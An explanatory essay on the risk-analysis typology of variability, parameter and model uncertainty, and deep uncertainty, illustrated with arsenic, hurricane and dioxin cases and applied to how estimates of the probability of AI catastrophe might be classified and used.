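# Variability, parameter and model uncertainty, and deep uncertainty, and where probabilities of AI catastrophe belong

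## The three kinds of uncertainty and the report that set them out

Risk analysts sort uncertainty into kinds because the sensible way to act depends on the source of the uncertainty. An engineer who doesn't know how high a river will rise next spring can look up a century of gauge readings and build for a very bad year. A toxicologist who doesn't know whether a chemical that causes tumours in mice also causes them in people needs experiments or, failing those, the judgment of colleagues. In other cases there are no readings, experiments would take too long, and experts disagree about how the system works.

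The same distinctions matter for artificial intelligence (AI). The probability of AI catastrophe, often called p(doom), is a person's estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction or comparable permanent harm by some date. Informed people's estimates range from near zero to near one. A policymaker who has to act on these estimates needs to know what kind of uncertainty lies behind them. More research or a careful average of the estimates may help if the experts disagree the way toxicologists do. If nobody knows how to settle the disagreement in time, the average may mean very little, and the policymaker needs a way to choose that does not depend on a single probability.

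The Institute of Medicine's *Environmental Decisions in the Face of Uncertainty* (2013) set out a typology for problems like this one, though its subject was pollution. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had asked how its officials should use numerical information about the uncertainty in risk estimates, and how they should explain that uncertainty to the public. Writers often credit the report to the National Research Council, which, like the Institute, was part of the US National Academies and had produced earlier reports on the subject in 1983, 1994 and 2009. The report's citation line names the Institute.

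EPA could not wait for better evidence. Several of the statutes it administers call for an "adequate" or "ample" margin of safety. With this wording, Congress accepted that the agency would set limits while the science was incomplete. The committee also looked beyond health, because the cost of a rule and the availability of technology to meet it can be as uncertain as the harm the rule prevents.

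### Distributions, models, parameters and expected value

A probability distribution lists the values a quantity might take and how probable each one is. In one of the committee's illustrations, fine particles in the air might cause anywhere from 10 to 10,000 premature deaths. An official learns little from that range alone. A distribution also shows how likely the number of deaths is to be near 10 and how likely it is to be near 10,000.

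A model is a simplified description of how some part of the world works, often a set of equations. A parameter is a number inside the model that the analyst holds fixed during one run and may change for the next. Suppose, to take another of the committee's examples, that a 10 percent rise in pollution raises a certain kind of mortality by 1 percent. If deaths rise in proportion to pollution, the model is

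change in deaths (%) = *b* × change in pollution (%)

and the parameter *b* is 0.1. If the true rise in deaths could lie anywhere between 0.5 and 1.5 percent, then *b* could lie anywhere between 0.05 and 0.15, and the analyst faces parameter uncertainty. If deaths might not rise in proportion at all, say because nothing happens below some threshold, the equation itself is in doubt. That is model uncertainty, and no amount of care over *b* will repair it.

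Expected value is the average outcome, with each possible outcome weighted by its probability. The Institute of Medicine committee illustrates it with a company division that must choose between a safe project earning $500,000 and a risky one earning $1 million if a certain event happens and nothing otherwise. If the event has a 40 percent chance of happening, the risky project has an expected value of 0.4 × $1,000,000 + 0.6 × $0 = $400,000, so a manager who wants the highest expected profit chooses the safe one.

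The calculation needs a single probability. If one adviser tells the manager the chance is 10 percent and another says 90 percent, the risky project is worth either $100,000 or $900,000, and the safe project's value lies between the two. Averaging the two estimates gives 50 percent, the probability at which the projects are worth the same.

The committee declined to say whether a probability is a long-run frequency, as some schools hold, or a degree of belief, as others do. It assumed only that probabilities always rest on some mix of logic, data and judgment, and that people should revise them as information comes in.

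### The three kinds

**Variability and heterogeneity** are real differences between people, places or occasions. People who live beside a petroleum refinery often breathe in more than ten times the pollution that the average person does, and some of them are more easily harmed by it. According to the committee, this kind of uncertainty is inherent in the system under study, decision makers cannot control it, and more information cannot reduce it. Analysts can still describe it more precisely by splitting a population by age, income or place, because there is usually less spread inside each group than across the whole. Other fields call this aleatory uncertainty, from the Latin for dice.

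**Model and parameter uncertainty**, together called epistemic uncertainty, come from a lack of knowledge. Analysts may not know which model fits the problem, which variables and mathematical form the model should have, or whether results from animals apply to people. The committee counts scientists' disagreements on such points as part of this uncertainty. Research can in theory reduce all of it.

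The choice of model can change an estimate greatly. When EPA estimated the dose of dioxin that changes the risk of cancer by 1 percent, it fitted two statistical models to data from the same study of exposed workers. One gave 1.38 nanograms per kilogram and the other gave 18.6, more than thirteen times as much. Analysts often have to extrapolate far below the doses anyone has observed, and the committee says there is rarely a theoretical basis for choosing one model over another.

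**Deep uncertainty** is uncertainty that research is unlikely to reduce before a decision must be made. The committee expects to find it where nobody understands the underlying processes, scientists fundamentally disagree about them, or no method exists for measuring them. The committee also adopts a 2003 definition by Robert Lempert and colleagues, under which uncertainty is deep when analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, the model that connects the variables, the probability distributions for the important quantities, or the value to place on the outcomes. Deep uncertainty tends to arise when the time horizon is very long or there is no relevant record.

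The committee's worked example is from Britain in the mid-1980s, when cattle began to get bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or mad cow disease. Manufacturers used serum from fetal calves to make childhood vaccines. Nobody knew whether cows passed the infectious agent to their unborn calves, whether the vaccines contained it, or what dose would make a child ill, and experiments to find out would take two or three years. Sir Michael Rawlins, who later recounted the episode, put the risk of lethal infectious disease at close to 100 percent if the country stopped vaccinating for three years. Officials kept vaccinating, and no BSE-related outbreak followed. Rawlins thought they had made the right decision, though perhaps not for the right reasons.

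Oddly, a laboratory could have answered most of the open questions in this example within three years, and the uncertainty was deep only because the decision was due sooner. With radioactive waste that may leak over the next 100,000 years, the uncertainty is deep because no experiment will run that long. In a third kind of case, everyone accepts the same forecast of what an oil spill will do but disagrees about how to weigh lost jobs against dead birds. Lempert's definition covers all three cases, although they have rather little in common.

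The Institute of Medicine committee also writes in its Summary that neither more data nor expert elicitation is likely to be productive when the key parties disagree about the model, the starting probabilities or the costs. Expert elicitation is a structured procedure for getting numerical judgments from specialists. Stated probabilities of AI catastrophe are mostly expert judgments, so their usefulness depends heavily on whether the key parties disagree in these ways about AI.

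### Which methods go with which kind

In Chapter 5, the Institute of Medicine committee matches each kind of uncertainty to a set of methods. The columns of its table follow American environmental law, under which some statutes let EPA consider only health and others also let it consider technology or costs.

| Kind of uncertainty | Health effects only | Technology availability | Costs and benefits |
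|---|---|---|---|
| Variability and heterogeneity | Safety or default factors where data are scarce; statistical distributions, including analysis of extremes, where data exist | Statistics for direct assessment and for comparing technologies | Statistics feeding cost-effectiveness, cost-benefit and multiattribute utility analysis |
| Model and parameter uncertainty | Expert judgment and safety or default factors where data are scarce; expert elicitation and probability distributions where data exist | Expert elicitation on what will be available; expert judgment on which technology to choose | Expert judgment feeding cost-effectiveness, cost-benefit and decision analysis |
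| Deep uncertainty | Scenario analysis and robust decision-making methods | The same | The same |

The methods in the top row are statistical. With plenty of data, an analyst fits a distribution to find out which groups are worse affected and by how much. When data are scarce, the agency uses a safety factor, a fixed margin to compensate for what it doesn't know. For instance, a 1996 law on pesticides requires an additional tenfold margin for infants and children. Multiattribute utility analysis, in the last column, scores each option on several goals and weights the scores.

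For parameter and model uncertainty, the middle row, specialists use their judgment to fill gaps in the data. For example, they judge how steep a dose-response curve is, or whether a new filter will work by the time a rule takes effect. The analyst then reruns the assessment with different equations and parameter values to see how much the result changes.

The bottom row has a single entry across all three columns, and the Institute of Medicine committee describes its purpose as fundamentally different. A scenario is a description of events that could reasonably happen. Analysts write several scenarios, make them as different as they plausibly can, and check whether a proposed rule would still limit the harm in each. The committee discourages assigning probabilities to individual scenarios. Robust decision making extends the idea by simulating the options across many futures and looking for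 options that perform acceptably in most of them. The committee thought deep uncertainty about technology would be rare, confined to the most speculative cases, such as cold fusion.

The step from the middle row to the bottom one matters because it changes how an analyst chooses between options. In either of the first two rows, the analyst usually ends up with a probability distribution, and can use it to compute each option's expected value and pick the highest. In the bottom row there may be no agreed distribution, so the committee asks which option holds up instead of which is best on average. Those questions can have different answers, and often do when the harm is irreversible.

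### Two categories or three

The Institute of Medicine committee classified uncertainty inconsistently in its report. The Summary lists three categories, with deep uncertainty as the third. Chapter 1 lists two, variability and heterogeneity in one and model and parameter uncertainty in the other, and treats deep uncertainty as a level that either can reach. Chapter 5 uses both schemes. Its table gives deep uncertainty a row alongside the other two kinds, which suggests that any given uncertainty belongs in only one row, but a note underneath repeats that the other two kinds can both be deep.

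The difference between the two readings affects the choice of method. On the three-category reading, each uncertainty is of one kind, which determines the method. On the Chapter 1 reading, an analyst has to ask both whether the uncertainty comes from real variation or from lack of knowledge, and whether it is so severe that nobody can settle the model, the probabilities or the values in time. Doubt about a model can therefore be both model uncertainty and deep uncertainty. The committee recommends expert elicitation for parameter and model uncertainty but doubts that it will help with deep uncertainty.

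Chapter 1 also contains a smaller inconsistency. The committee writes that variability occurs within a probability distribution that analysts know or can find out. Deep uncertainty includes cases in which they cannot find out the distribution. Read strictly, the committee's description of variability would rule out deep variability, but the committee says variability can be deep.

The most likely way to repair the idea of "deep variability" is to separate the variation from people's knowledge of it. Earthquakes near a waste store will vary in size over the next 100,000 years whatever anyone knows, but people may be deeply uncertain about how often large ones will occur. That uncertainty is a lack of knowledge, so "deep variability" is epistemic uncertainty about a frequency.

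The border between model uncertainty and deep uncertainty is no clearer, because the committee's criteria for both include disagreement among scientists about the right model. The uncertainty is deep if research will not resolve that disagreement soon enough. In Appendix A, the Institute of Medicine committee acknowledges that there is no operational definition of the point at which a lack of consensus about models becomes deep uncertainty, and that the line can move. For example, planners of nuclear waste stores consider future climates, volcanoes and human intruders 10,000 to 100,000 years ahead, and some of these uncertainties may become more or less deep over time.

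So anyone who wants to classify a disputed probability has to supply a test that the committee did not provide. The width of the disagreement cannot be that test, because early guesses about any unfamiliar hazard might range from near zero to near one, as estimates of the chance of AI catastrophe do, a year before somebody runs the decisive experiment. Whoever classifies the probability has to state when the decision is due, what evidence could arrive before then, and whose agreement counts.

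If any of those changes, the label may change too. A ministry that must act this year may be right to call the uncertainty deep, while a foundation planning research for the next decade may be right not to, even if both are looking at the same estimates. On the committee's criteria, whether uncertainty is deep depends at least as much on the people deciding and their deadline as on the hazard.

The committee suggests running both kinds of analysis to rely less on the label. If the option with the highest expected value also does acceptably across the scenarios, it hardly matters which kind of uncertainty the problem was classified under. The committee says only that this may work in some cases, and it warns that all uncertainty analysis is costly, especially deep uncertainty analysis. It advises officials to ask at the outset whether any such analysis could change the decision.

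### Two other ways to divide the field

Chemical risk assessors had long used these words differently. *Uncertainty and Variability*, a chapter of the National Research Council's 2009 report *Science and Decisions*, defines uncertainty as missing or incomplete information and variability as true differences between people or places. Under these definitions, variability is not a kind of uncertainty.

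The 2009 report separates variability from uncertainty for a practical reason. Research may settle whether a chemical that causes cancer in rodents also causes it in people, and regulators can make a cautious assumption in the meantime. They have to plan for children being more susceptible than adults, because more study won't change that. The 2013 committee knew this usage but chose to count variability as a type of uncertainty. It noted that climate researchers already did so, and that an official setting a standard has to consider missing information, variability, and uncertainty about the variability. The two committees differ little in substance, but "uncertainty" covers less in the 2009 report than in the 2013 one.

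The 2009 National Academies committee drew a distinction within lack of knowledge that is more useful for hard cases. An analyst can be unsure whether a cause has an effect at all, or unsure how strong the effect is. Uncertainty about an effect's strength is usually easy enough to express as a distribution. Uncertainty about whether the effect exists is harder to express, and the committee described two ways to handle it.

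One way to represent uncertainty about an effect is a single distribution, with some probability at zero for the chance that there is no effect and the rest spread over positive values. The other is a set of separate scenarios (no effect, an effect proportional to dose, an effect that follows some other curve), each analyzed as if it were true. The committee noted that assigning probabilities to the competing equations is often difficult. It also warned against focusing on what is easy to measure, such as how much water people drink, when the larger doubt is whether children are especially sensitive to what is in it.

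The 2009 chapter has no category of deep uncertainty, although the committee accepted that some uncertainties cannot be quantified even by expert elicitation. The chapter therefore presents scenarios without probabilities as one way to treat ordinary model uncertainty. Four years later, the Institute of Medicine committee put such scenarios in the row for deep uncertainty.

A third scheme takes the dimensions apart from the start. Walker, Harremoës and colleagues (2003), in *Defining Uncertainty*, define uncertainty as any departure from complete determinism, an ideal they regard as unachievable, and ask three separate things about it:

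- **Location** is the part of the analysis where the uncertainty enters. It may lie in how people frame the problem and draw its boundaries, in the structure of the model or its computer code, in the input data, or in the parameters. All of these add up in the model's outcome.
- **Level** is how severe the uncertainty is, on a scale from determinism to total ignorance, where people do not even know that they do not know.
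- **Nature** is whether the uncertainty comes from imperfect knowledge or from variability.

Three levels lie between the two ends of the scale. Under statistical uncertainty, analysts can adequately describe what they do not know in statistical terms. Under scenario uncertainty, they can list a range of possible outcomes but understand the mechanisms too poorly to say how probable each one is. Under recognised ignorance, even the basis for writing scenarios is weak. Research will reduce some of this ignorance but not the rest.

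Level and nature are separate questions, so variability may occur at any level of uncertainty, as Walker and colleagues say. They borrow an example about the weights of newborn babies. Someone could compile a precise distribution of the weights of all babies born in Washington, D.C. in 2000, but in 2003, when they were writing, nobody could be nearly as sure of the distribution for 2020. The weights vary in both years, but the level of uncertainty about their distribution differs.

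The Institute of Medicine's Chapter 1 comes close to this scheme by treating deep uncertainty as a level of uncertainty and the other two kinds as natures. Readers can make the 2013 typology consistent by reading it this way and ignoring the three-part list in the Summary.

Walker and colleagues deliberately took the modeller's point of view and left out the policymaker's uncertainty about how to value outcomes, which is one of the three parts of Lempert's definition. They also give no sharp test for telling the scheme's levels apart. They recommend filling in a matrix, location by location, but admit that one input can belong at several levels at once, that it will not always be clear which part belongs at which level, and that the matrix holds only for a particular moment.

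*Deep Uncertainty*, a 2013 encyclopedia entry by Walker, Lempert and Kwakkel, presents a later version of the scale that comes closer to a test for telling the levels apart. It sets five levels between complete certainty and total ignorance and distinguishes them by what an analyst can supply. It also brings back the question of values by including the weights that different stakeholders put on the outcomes.

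1. The future is clear enough that small adjustments to the parameters will do.
2. The analyst can give probabilities for the alternative futures.
3. The analyst can rank the futures from more to less likely but cannot give probabilities.
4. The analyst can list plausible futures but cannot rank them, either because the knowledge is missing or because the decision makers cannot agree on a ranking. Lempert's definition of deep uncertainty belongs here.
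5. The analyst knows only that he or she does not know.

This test is easier to apply than anything in the 2013 report, since one can at least ask people for probabilities. But it is too easy to pass, because almost anyone will name a percentage for almost anything if pressed, and the test is plainly meant to require a figure that the available knowledge supports. For example, a forecaster who puts the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 5 percent is working at the second level, and so is a colleague who puts it at 90 percent. A government that has to listen to both, and has no accepted way to choose between them, may be at the fourth level.

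## Population data: the tools for variability

A probability is easiest to defend when it comes from counting. If researchers follow 10,000 people for a year and 30 of them fall ill, they can put the yearly risk at 30 in 10,000. Repeating the count at different ages, places or levels of exposure gives a distribution of risk. These estimates assume that the people studied resemble the people at risk, that one person's illness doesn't make another's more likely, and that the cause of the illness keeps working the same way. They also require a population of past cases, and it is not obvious that AI catastrophe has one.

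Suppose that 10 percent of a population is unusually sensitive to a pollutant, and a researcher tests a random sample to estimate that share. The standard error of the estimate is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), where *p* is the true share and *n* is the number of people tested. About 95 percent of estimates fall within two standard errors of the true share, which is 6 percentage points for a sample of 100 people and 0.6 for a sample of 10,000. The larger sample makes the estimate more precise, but it does not reduce the variation in sensitivity across the population.

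Rare harms require much larger samples. If none of *n* people falls ill, the risk could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. Showing that a risk is below 1 in 100,000 therefore requires about 300,000 people with no cases among them.

### Averages and the groups behind them

Now suppose that 90 percent of people face a lifetime risk of 1 in 100,000 and the other 10 percent face 1 in 1,000. The average risk is

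0.9 × 0.00001 + 0.1 × 0.001 = 0.000109, or 1.09 in 10,000.

Nobody faces that risk. It is eleven times too high for most people and nine times too low for the rest.

In a city of a million people, the average risk correctly predicts 109 cases, which is all a hospital planner needs to know. But 100 of those cases occur among the 100,000 people at high risk. Suppose a regulator who sees only the average sets a limit of 1 in 10,000 and meets it by cutting everyone's risk by a tenth. The average falls to 0.98 in 10,000, but the high-risk group still faces nine times the limit. Halving only that group's risk would prevent 50 cases, compared with 11 from cutting everyone's risk by a tenth.

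Statisticians call this kind of splitting stratification. It works only if analysts know which trait to split by, and each split leaves fewer people in each group. The Institute of Medicine committee warns that a sample may be too small to reveal real differences between groups, and that analysts sometimes may not use certain social or demographic variables.

### Safety factors and how caution compounds

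When data are too limited to show who is sensitive or by how much, regulators use safety factors. For harms other than cancer, EPA often starts from the highest dose at which test animals show no significant ill effects. It typically divides by 10 in case people are more sensitive than the animals, and by another 10 because some people are more sensitive than others. If the starting dose in rats is 5 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day, the acceptable dose for people is 5/(10 × 10) = 0.05 milligrams per kilogram a day.

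According to the Institute of Medicine committee, the accuracy of these factors is largely unknown, so the uncertainty in the final dose generally cannot be quantified. Occasionally there are enough data to check a factor. When a National Academies panel looked at how differently people's bodies process methylmercury, a poison that builds up in fish, it recommended a factor of two to three for that variation instead of the usual ten.

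Cautious assumptions also multiply. Suppose an exposure estimate is the product of three quantities: the concentration of a chemical in water, the amount a person drinks, and the fraction the body absorbs. The three vary independently, the logarithm of each follows a bell curve, and the 95th percentile of each is five times its median. An analyst who uses the 95th percentile for all three gets 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 times the median result. The true 95th percentile of the product is only about 16 times the median, because few people are near the top on all three counts. About 1 person in 450 would exceed the analyst's estimate, rather than the intended 1 in 20. With ten such quantities, about 1 in 10 million would exceed it.

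The effect is much weaker when one quantity varies far more than the others. If one of the three has ten times the spread of each of the others on the logarithmic scale, the same three cautious choices leave out about 1 person in 40, close to what the analyst intended.

The evidence on real assessments is similarly mixed. A 1994 study by Cullen, which the Institute of Medicine committee cites, found some cases in which "conservatism compounds dramatically" and others in which the effect was less notable. The committee thought it unclear how extensive the problem was in practice. It objected to safety factors partly because analysts, rather than the officials responsible for the rule, make the judgments in them about how cautious to be.

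Safety factors remain in use because they are quick and consistent, and because the alternative is also uncertain. Assessors tend to keep a default unless the new data are clearly less uncertain, which is hard to judge because nobody knows how uncertain the default is.

### Two-dimensional Monte Carlo simulation

In a Monte Carlo simulation, a computer draws a random value for each quantity from its distribution, calculates the result, and repeats this thousands of times to produce a distribution of results. This avoids combining worst-case values for every quantity.

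A simple simulation of this kind can mix up variability and lack of knowledge. Suppose it gives a 5 percent chance that a person's risk exceeds 30 in 10,000. Perhaps 5 percent of people drink enough water to face that risk, in which case officials can warn them. Or perhaps everybody will face it if the chemical turns out to be more potent than expected, in which case a warning to heavy drinkers misses the point and better research on potency might be worth paying for. Two-dimensional Monte Carlo keeps these possibilities apart by using two loops:

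1. The outer loop draws one value for each uncertain parameter that applies to everyone, such as the chemical's potency.
2. The inner loop holds that value fixed and draws several thousand simulated people, each with their own water intake and body weight. The computer works out each person's risk, and sorting the risks from low to high gives one distribution.
3. The computer goes back to the outer loop, draws a new potency, and simulates the population again.
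4. After perhaps 1,000 rounds there are 1,000 distributions, which form a band when an analyst plots them together.

The slope of each curve comes from differences between people, and the width of the band comes from uncertainty about the parameters. Suppose the median person drinks 1 litre of contaminated water a day and the person at the 95th percentile drinks 3. Each daily litre adds a risk of 10 in 10,000, with a 95 percent range from 5 to 20 in 10,000.

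| Potency drawn in the outer loop | Risk per 10,000, median drinker | Risk per 10,000, heavy drinker |
|---|---|---|
| Low end of the range | 5 | 15 |
| Central value | 10 | 30 |
| High end of the range | 20 | 60 |

Better toxicology would bring the rows closer together, but no research will do the same for the columns, although people could change how much they drink. The outer loop needs a probability distribution for potency, and if the equation linking dose to risk is wrong, every curve in the band is wrong too.

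### Arsenic in drinking water

Arsenic gave regulators an unusually good population to count. People in southwestern Taiwan had drunk from contaminated wells since early in the twentieth century, many of them all their lives. The National Research Council's *Arsenic in Drinking Water* (2001) used their cancer records to estimate the extra lifetime cases per 10,000 Americans at four concentrations:

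| Cancer and sex | 3 parts per billion | 5 parts per billion | 10 parts per billion | 20 parts per billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bladder cancer, women | 4 | 6 | 12 | 24 |
| Bladder cancer, men | 7 | 11 | 23 | 45 |
| Lung cancer, women | 5 | 9 | 18 | 36 |
| Lung cancer, men | 4 | 7 | 14 | 27 |

At 10 parts per billion, the two cancers together account for 30 extra cases per 10,000 women and 37 per 10,000 men. These are central estimates with no safety factor.

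The sample was large enough to keep the sampling error within 12 percent either way, but the panel warned that this margin did not show the true uncertainty. The panel had applied the proportional increase in bladder and lung cancer it found in Taiwan to American background rates, which are higher than Taiwan's. With Taiwanese background rates, the totals at 10 parts per billion fall to 14 for women and 13 for men. The panel's members could not agree on whether the American rates were the better choice. A larger Taiwanese sample would not have resolved this, because the doubt was about how to apply results from one population to another.

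The table also divides people only by sex. The National Research Council panel knew that people differ markedly in how they metabolise arsenic but did not know how to include that in the calculation. Smoking may matter as well. *Utility of Recent Studies to Assess the National Research Council 2001 Estimates* (Gibb, Haver and colleagues, 2010) describes a study of men in Bangladesh in which lung cancer risk rose with arsenic exposure among smokers but showed no trend among non-smokers. If the same pattern holds elsewhere, the lung cancer rows are misleading averages, too low for smokers and too high for non-smokers.

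Checking the figures against American cases would be difficult. Gibb and colleagues calculate that the extra risk of lung cancer at 10 parts per billion is 30 to 50 times smaller than the risk Americans already face. They found that the 14 newer studies they reviewed had limited power to detect an effect of the predicted size, because the studies included too few people or covered less than a lifetime of exposure.

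The Institute of Medicine committee liked that the panel had estimated the risk for each possible standard and left the choice to EPA. The agency had already chosen a limit of 10 parts per billion in January 2001 and kept it that October, even though the panel's risk estimates were higher than those behind the rule. EPA is required by law to consider cost and feasibility as well as health when it sets an enforceable limit.

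EPA's *IRIS Toxicological Review of Inorganic Arsenic* (2025) has since raised the official cancer slope factor from 1.5 to 32, according to *Inorganic Arsenic Human Health Toxicity Update* (Meyers, Griffin and Lynch, 2025). The slope factor is the extra lifetime cancer risk for each milligram per kilogram of body weight taken in daily. For a 70-kilogram adult who drinks a litre a day at 10 parts per billion, the change raises the estimated risk from about 2 in 10,000 to about 46 in 10,000. The panel's 2001 figures were much closer to the new value than to the old one.

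### Extreme values and fat tails

For some hazards the middle of the distribution hardly matters. A levee has to withstand the worst storm in its lifetime, and most years of data contain nothing like that storm. Extreme-value analysis deals with this by keeping only the largest observation from each year, say the highest storm surge, and fitting a curve made for maxima. The usual one gives the probability that a year's highest surge stays below *x*:

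G(*x*) = exp{−[1 + ξ(*x* − μ)/σ]^(−1/ξ)}

μ sets the typical size of the yearly maximum, σ sets its spread, and ξ sets how quickly the chance of very large values falls. The engineer finds the *x* at which G equals 0.99, which is the 100-year surge. It has a 1 percent chance of being exceeded in any year and a 26 percent chance of being exceeded at least once in 30 years.

When ξ is above zero, the distribution has a fat tail, so very large events are rare but much less rare than under a bell curve. The difference is hard to see in ordinary records. Suppose a coast has a 2-metre surge once in 10 years and a 4-metre surge once in 100. If every extra 2 metres makes a surge ten times rarer, an 8-metre surge comes once in 10,000 years. If every doubling of height makes it ten times rarer, which is a fat tail, the same surge comes once in 1,000 years. Both curves fit the two known points exactly,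 and a century of readings probably couldn't show which is right, because it would probably contain no 8-metre surge.

### The once-in-100-years hurricane at New Orleans

While the US Army Corps of Engineers was building levees and floodwalls at New Orleans in the 1970s and 1980s, it estimated that a Category 4 hurricane, on a wind-speed scale of 1 to 5, would occur there once in 100 years. In a 2008 criticism that the Institute of Medicine committee repeats, Southwell and von Winterfeldt pointed out that two hurricanes of Category 3 or higher, Betsy in 1965 and Camille in 1969, had struck nearby in the 20 years before the estimate. Katrina flooded more than 80 percent of the city in 2005, and Gustav followed in 2008.

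These storms are weaker evidence against the estimate than they look. Betsy and Katrina were Category 3 when they reached Louisiana, Gustav had weakened to Category 2, and Camille, at Category 5, came ashore in Mississippi. A longer record doesn't settle the question either. The American Society of Civil Engineers' *The New Orleans Hurricane Protection System* lists the major hurricanes in or near southeast Louisiana from 1851 to 2005. Excluding two whose ratings apply to Florida, four were Category 4 or higher at landfall, but the list places only one of them, in 1915, at New Orleans itself. A true rate of once in 100 years is compatible with either count. One storm in 155 years is compatible with rates from once in 28 years to once in about 6,000, and four storms with rates from once in 15 years to once in about 140.

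The Corps's design work had clearer faults. It built to a model storm that it expected once in 200 years along the Louisiana coast, according to The Lens' *New Orleans' flood protection system* (2014). The American Society of Civil Engineers panel found that the criteria for this storm came from hurricanes between 1900 and 1956, so they left out Betsy and Camille. The government updated the criteria in 1979, but the Corps apparently did not use the new ones even for a project it designed afterwards.

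That is a bad fit, meaning the analyst has the wrong distribution for a process that stays the same. At New Orleans the process was changing as well. By 2005 the walls along one canal stood more than 2 feet below their intended height, mostly because the ground was sinking. A surge that the walls would have held back when new could now go over the top, so even a perfect distribution of hurricanes would have understated the risk of a flood.

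If the problem is a bad fit, the analyst should use the whole record and allow for a fatter tail. If the process has changed, the older part of the record is misleading, and including it makes the estimate worse. But the Institute of Medicine committee points out that it may be impossible in practice to tell which has happened.

Suppose engineers expect a disaster once in 100 years and get two in 40 years. They may have underestimated a constant rate, or the rate may have risen. If the rate was always once in 40 years, the chance of two or more disasters is 26 percent. If it was once in 100 years for the first 20 years and once in 25 after that, the chance is also 26 percent, because both histories lead one to expect one disaster over the period. Only the timing of the disasters could distinguish the two explanations, and even if both came in the second 20 years, that would favour a changed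 rate by less than 3 to 1.

After Katrina, the Army Corps of Engineers' own investigators called the design-storm method outdated and the 100-year standard "far too risky". The National Research Council's *The IPET Draft Final Report* suggested that many experts would share these conclusions. The rebuilt system is still designed to the 100-year level, but this time the Corps added allowances for rising seas, sinking ground and possibly stronger or more frequent storms. Engineers cannot get those allowances by counting past hurricanes, so they rely on models and on judgment about what the models leave out.

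## Models and expert judgment: the tools for parameter and model uncertainty

The arsenic panel could count cancers in Taiwan quite precisely but still had to judge how to apply the result to Americans. The problem is harder when the number an analyst needs lies outside the range of existing observations. Analysts then compare several models or ask specialists, and either way the resulting probability depends partly on judgment.

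### Two curves through the same dioxin data

The National Research Council's *Health Risks from Dioxin and Related Compounds* (2006), a review of EPA's dioxin assessment, gives a 95 percent range for each of the agency's two estimates of the dose that adds 1 percentage point to the risk of cancer, in nanograms per kilogram of body weight:

| Model | Central estimate | Low end | High end |
|---|---|---|---|
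| Power curve | 1.38 | 0.71 | 8.95 |
| Piecewise linear curve | 18.6 | 11.5 | 49 |

The range within each row is parameter uncertainty, because the analyst accepts the curve and doubts only how steep it is. The gap between the rows is model uncertainty. The two ranges don't overlap, so an analyst who reported only one curve's range would rule out every value in the other's.

The curves differ most at low doses. Under the power curve, each doubling of exposure raises the risk of cancer by about 7 percent, whether the exposure is small or large, so much of the harm comes from the first small amounts. Under the piecewise linear curve, the risk rises by about 1.5 percent for every 1,000 units of lifetime exposure, up to a cut-off, and small amounts add very little. EPA dropped the power curve because it implied an unreasonably high risk from the dioxin that everyone already carries. The National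 Research Council panel objected that EPA had given no criteria for what was reasonable. It wanted the agency either to justify the exclusion or to consider the curve as valid as the others.

Parameter uncertainty can be larger than model uncertainty. In a study of workers in Hamburg, three curves gave central estimates of 6, 18.2 and 32.2 nanograms, but the range around the lowest estimate alone was 3 to 150 nanograms.

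On the American figures, the power model implies a standard 13 times as strict as the linear model does. EPA draws a straight line from the dose that adds 1 percentage point of risk down to zero, so a limit that holds the added risk to 1 in 100,000 is a thousandth of that dose. This limit is 0.00138 nanograms per kilogram under the power model and 0.0186 under the linear one. The Institute of Medicine committee was therefore wrong to write that choosing the linear model could lead to a standard more than ten times as strict.

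The committee may have confused this choice with the one about doses below those observed, where an analyst can either extend a straight line to zero or assume a threshold below which dioxin has no effect. The linear option is indeed the stricter of those two. The 2006 panel favoured a threshold, though it could not rule out a straight line.

### Averaging across models

The 2006 panel suggested that EPA could assign a probability to each option for each disputed assumption and so build one distribution. Bayesian model averaging is the standard formal way to do this. For an unknown quantity *Q*, data *D* and candidate models *M*₁ to *M*ₖ, the formula is

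P(*Q* | *D*) = Σ P(*Q* | *M*ᵢ, *D*) × P(*M*ᵢ | *D*)

Each model produces its own distribution for *Q*, and the analyst adds them up, weighting each by the probability of the model given the data. Those weights come from Bayes' rule:

P(*M*ᵢ | *D*) = P(*D* | *M*ᵢ) P(*M*ᵢ) / Σ P(*D* | *M*ⱼ) P(*M*ⱼ)

P(*M*ᵢ) is the probability the analyst gave the model before seeing the data. P(*D* | *M*ᵢ) is how probable the data were under the model, averaged over the parameter values that seemed plausible beforehand. A very flexible model fits many possible data sets, so it assigns less probability to the actual one and gets less weight.

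At a body burden of 1 nanogram of dioxin per kilogram, with EPA's straight-line extrapolation to zero, the added risk is 0.72 percent under the power model and 0.054 percent under the linear model. Weighting the two models equally gives an average of 0.39 percent. If the power model gets a weight of only 10 percent, the average falls to 0.12 percent, and the power model still accounts for three-fifths of it. Its share drops below a tenth only when its weight is under 1 percent. So an analyst can't ignore the power model just because they think it is probably wrong.

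The formula's weights add up to one, so it leaves no probability for a model that nobody thought of. As data accumulate, nearly all the weight usually goes to whichever listed model is closest to the truth, and the resulting average looks precise even if that model is badly wrong. The method is therefore reliable only if the list contains the true model or a good approximation of it.

Another problem is that the starting probabilities depend on which models the analyst lists. An analyst who treats two dioxin curves as equally likely gives each a probability of one half. If the analyst adds two slight variants of the linear curve and again treats all the candidates as equally likely, the power curve's probability falls to a quarter, although nobody has learned anything about dioxin. The data may also not show which model is better at the doses the public receives, because curves that fit the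 data on exposed workers about equally well can diverge at those much lower doses.

In *Uncertainty and Decision in Climate Change Economics*, Heal and Millner (2013) compared 20 published distributions for climate sensitivity, the long-run warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide, and found all of these problems. Scientists do not agree on a best climate model, and the models are not independent, since modellers calibrate them on related data. Nobody can collect the data that would decide between them, because that would take a controlled experiment on a second Earth. The distributions are still informative, since they make warming below 1°C look very unlikely and put most of the probability between 2 and 4.5°C. They differ mainly in the upper tail, which matters most to anyone worried about catastrophe.

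Relying on one model can hide a lot of uncertainty. Heal and Millner describe a reanalysis of seven studies of the economic damage from climate change, most of which had used a single climate model. Using the full set of models made the 95 percent ranges up to five times as wide.

Experts might be able to weight the models when data can't supply the weights. The Institute of Medicine committee mentions a project in which specialists weighted five models of the flow system around Death Valley, but the committee knew of only a handful of such exercises in environmental work. Experts more often give a distribution for the quantity itself.

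### Twelve experts on fine particles

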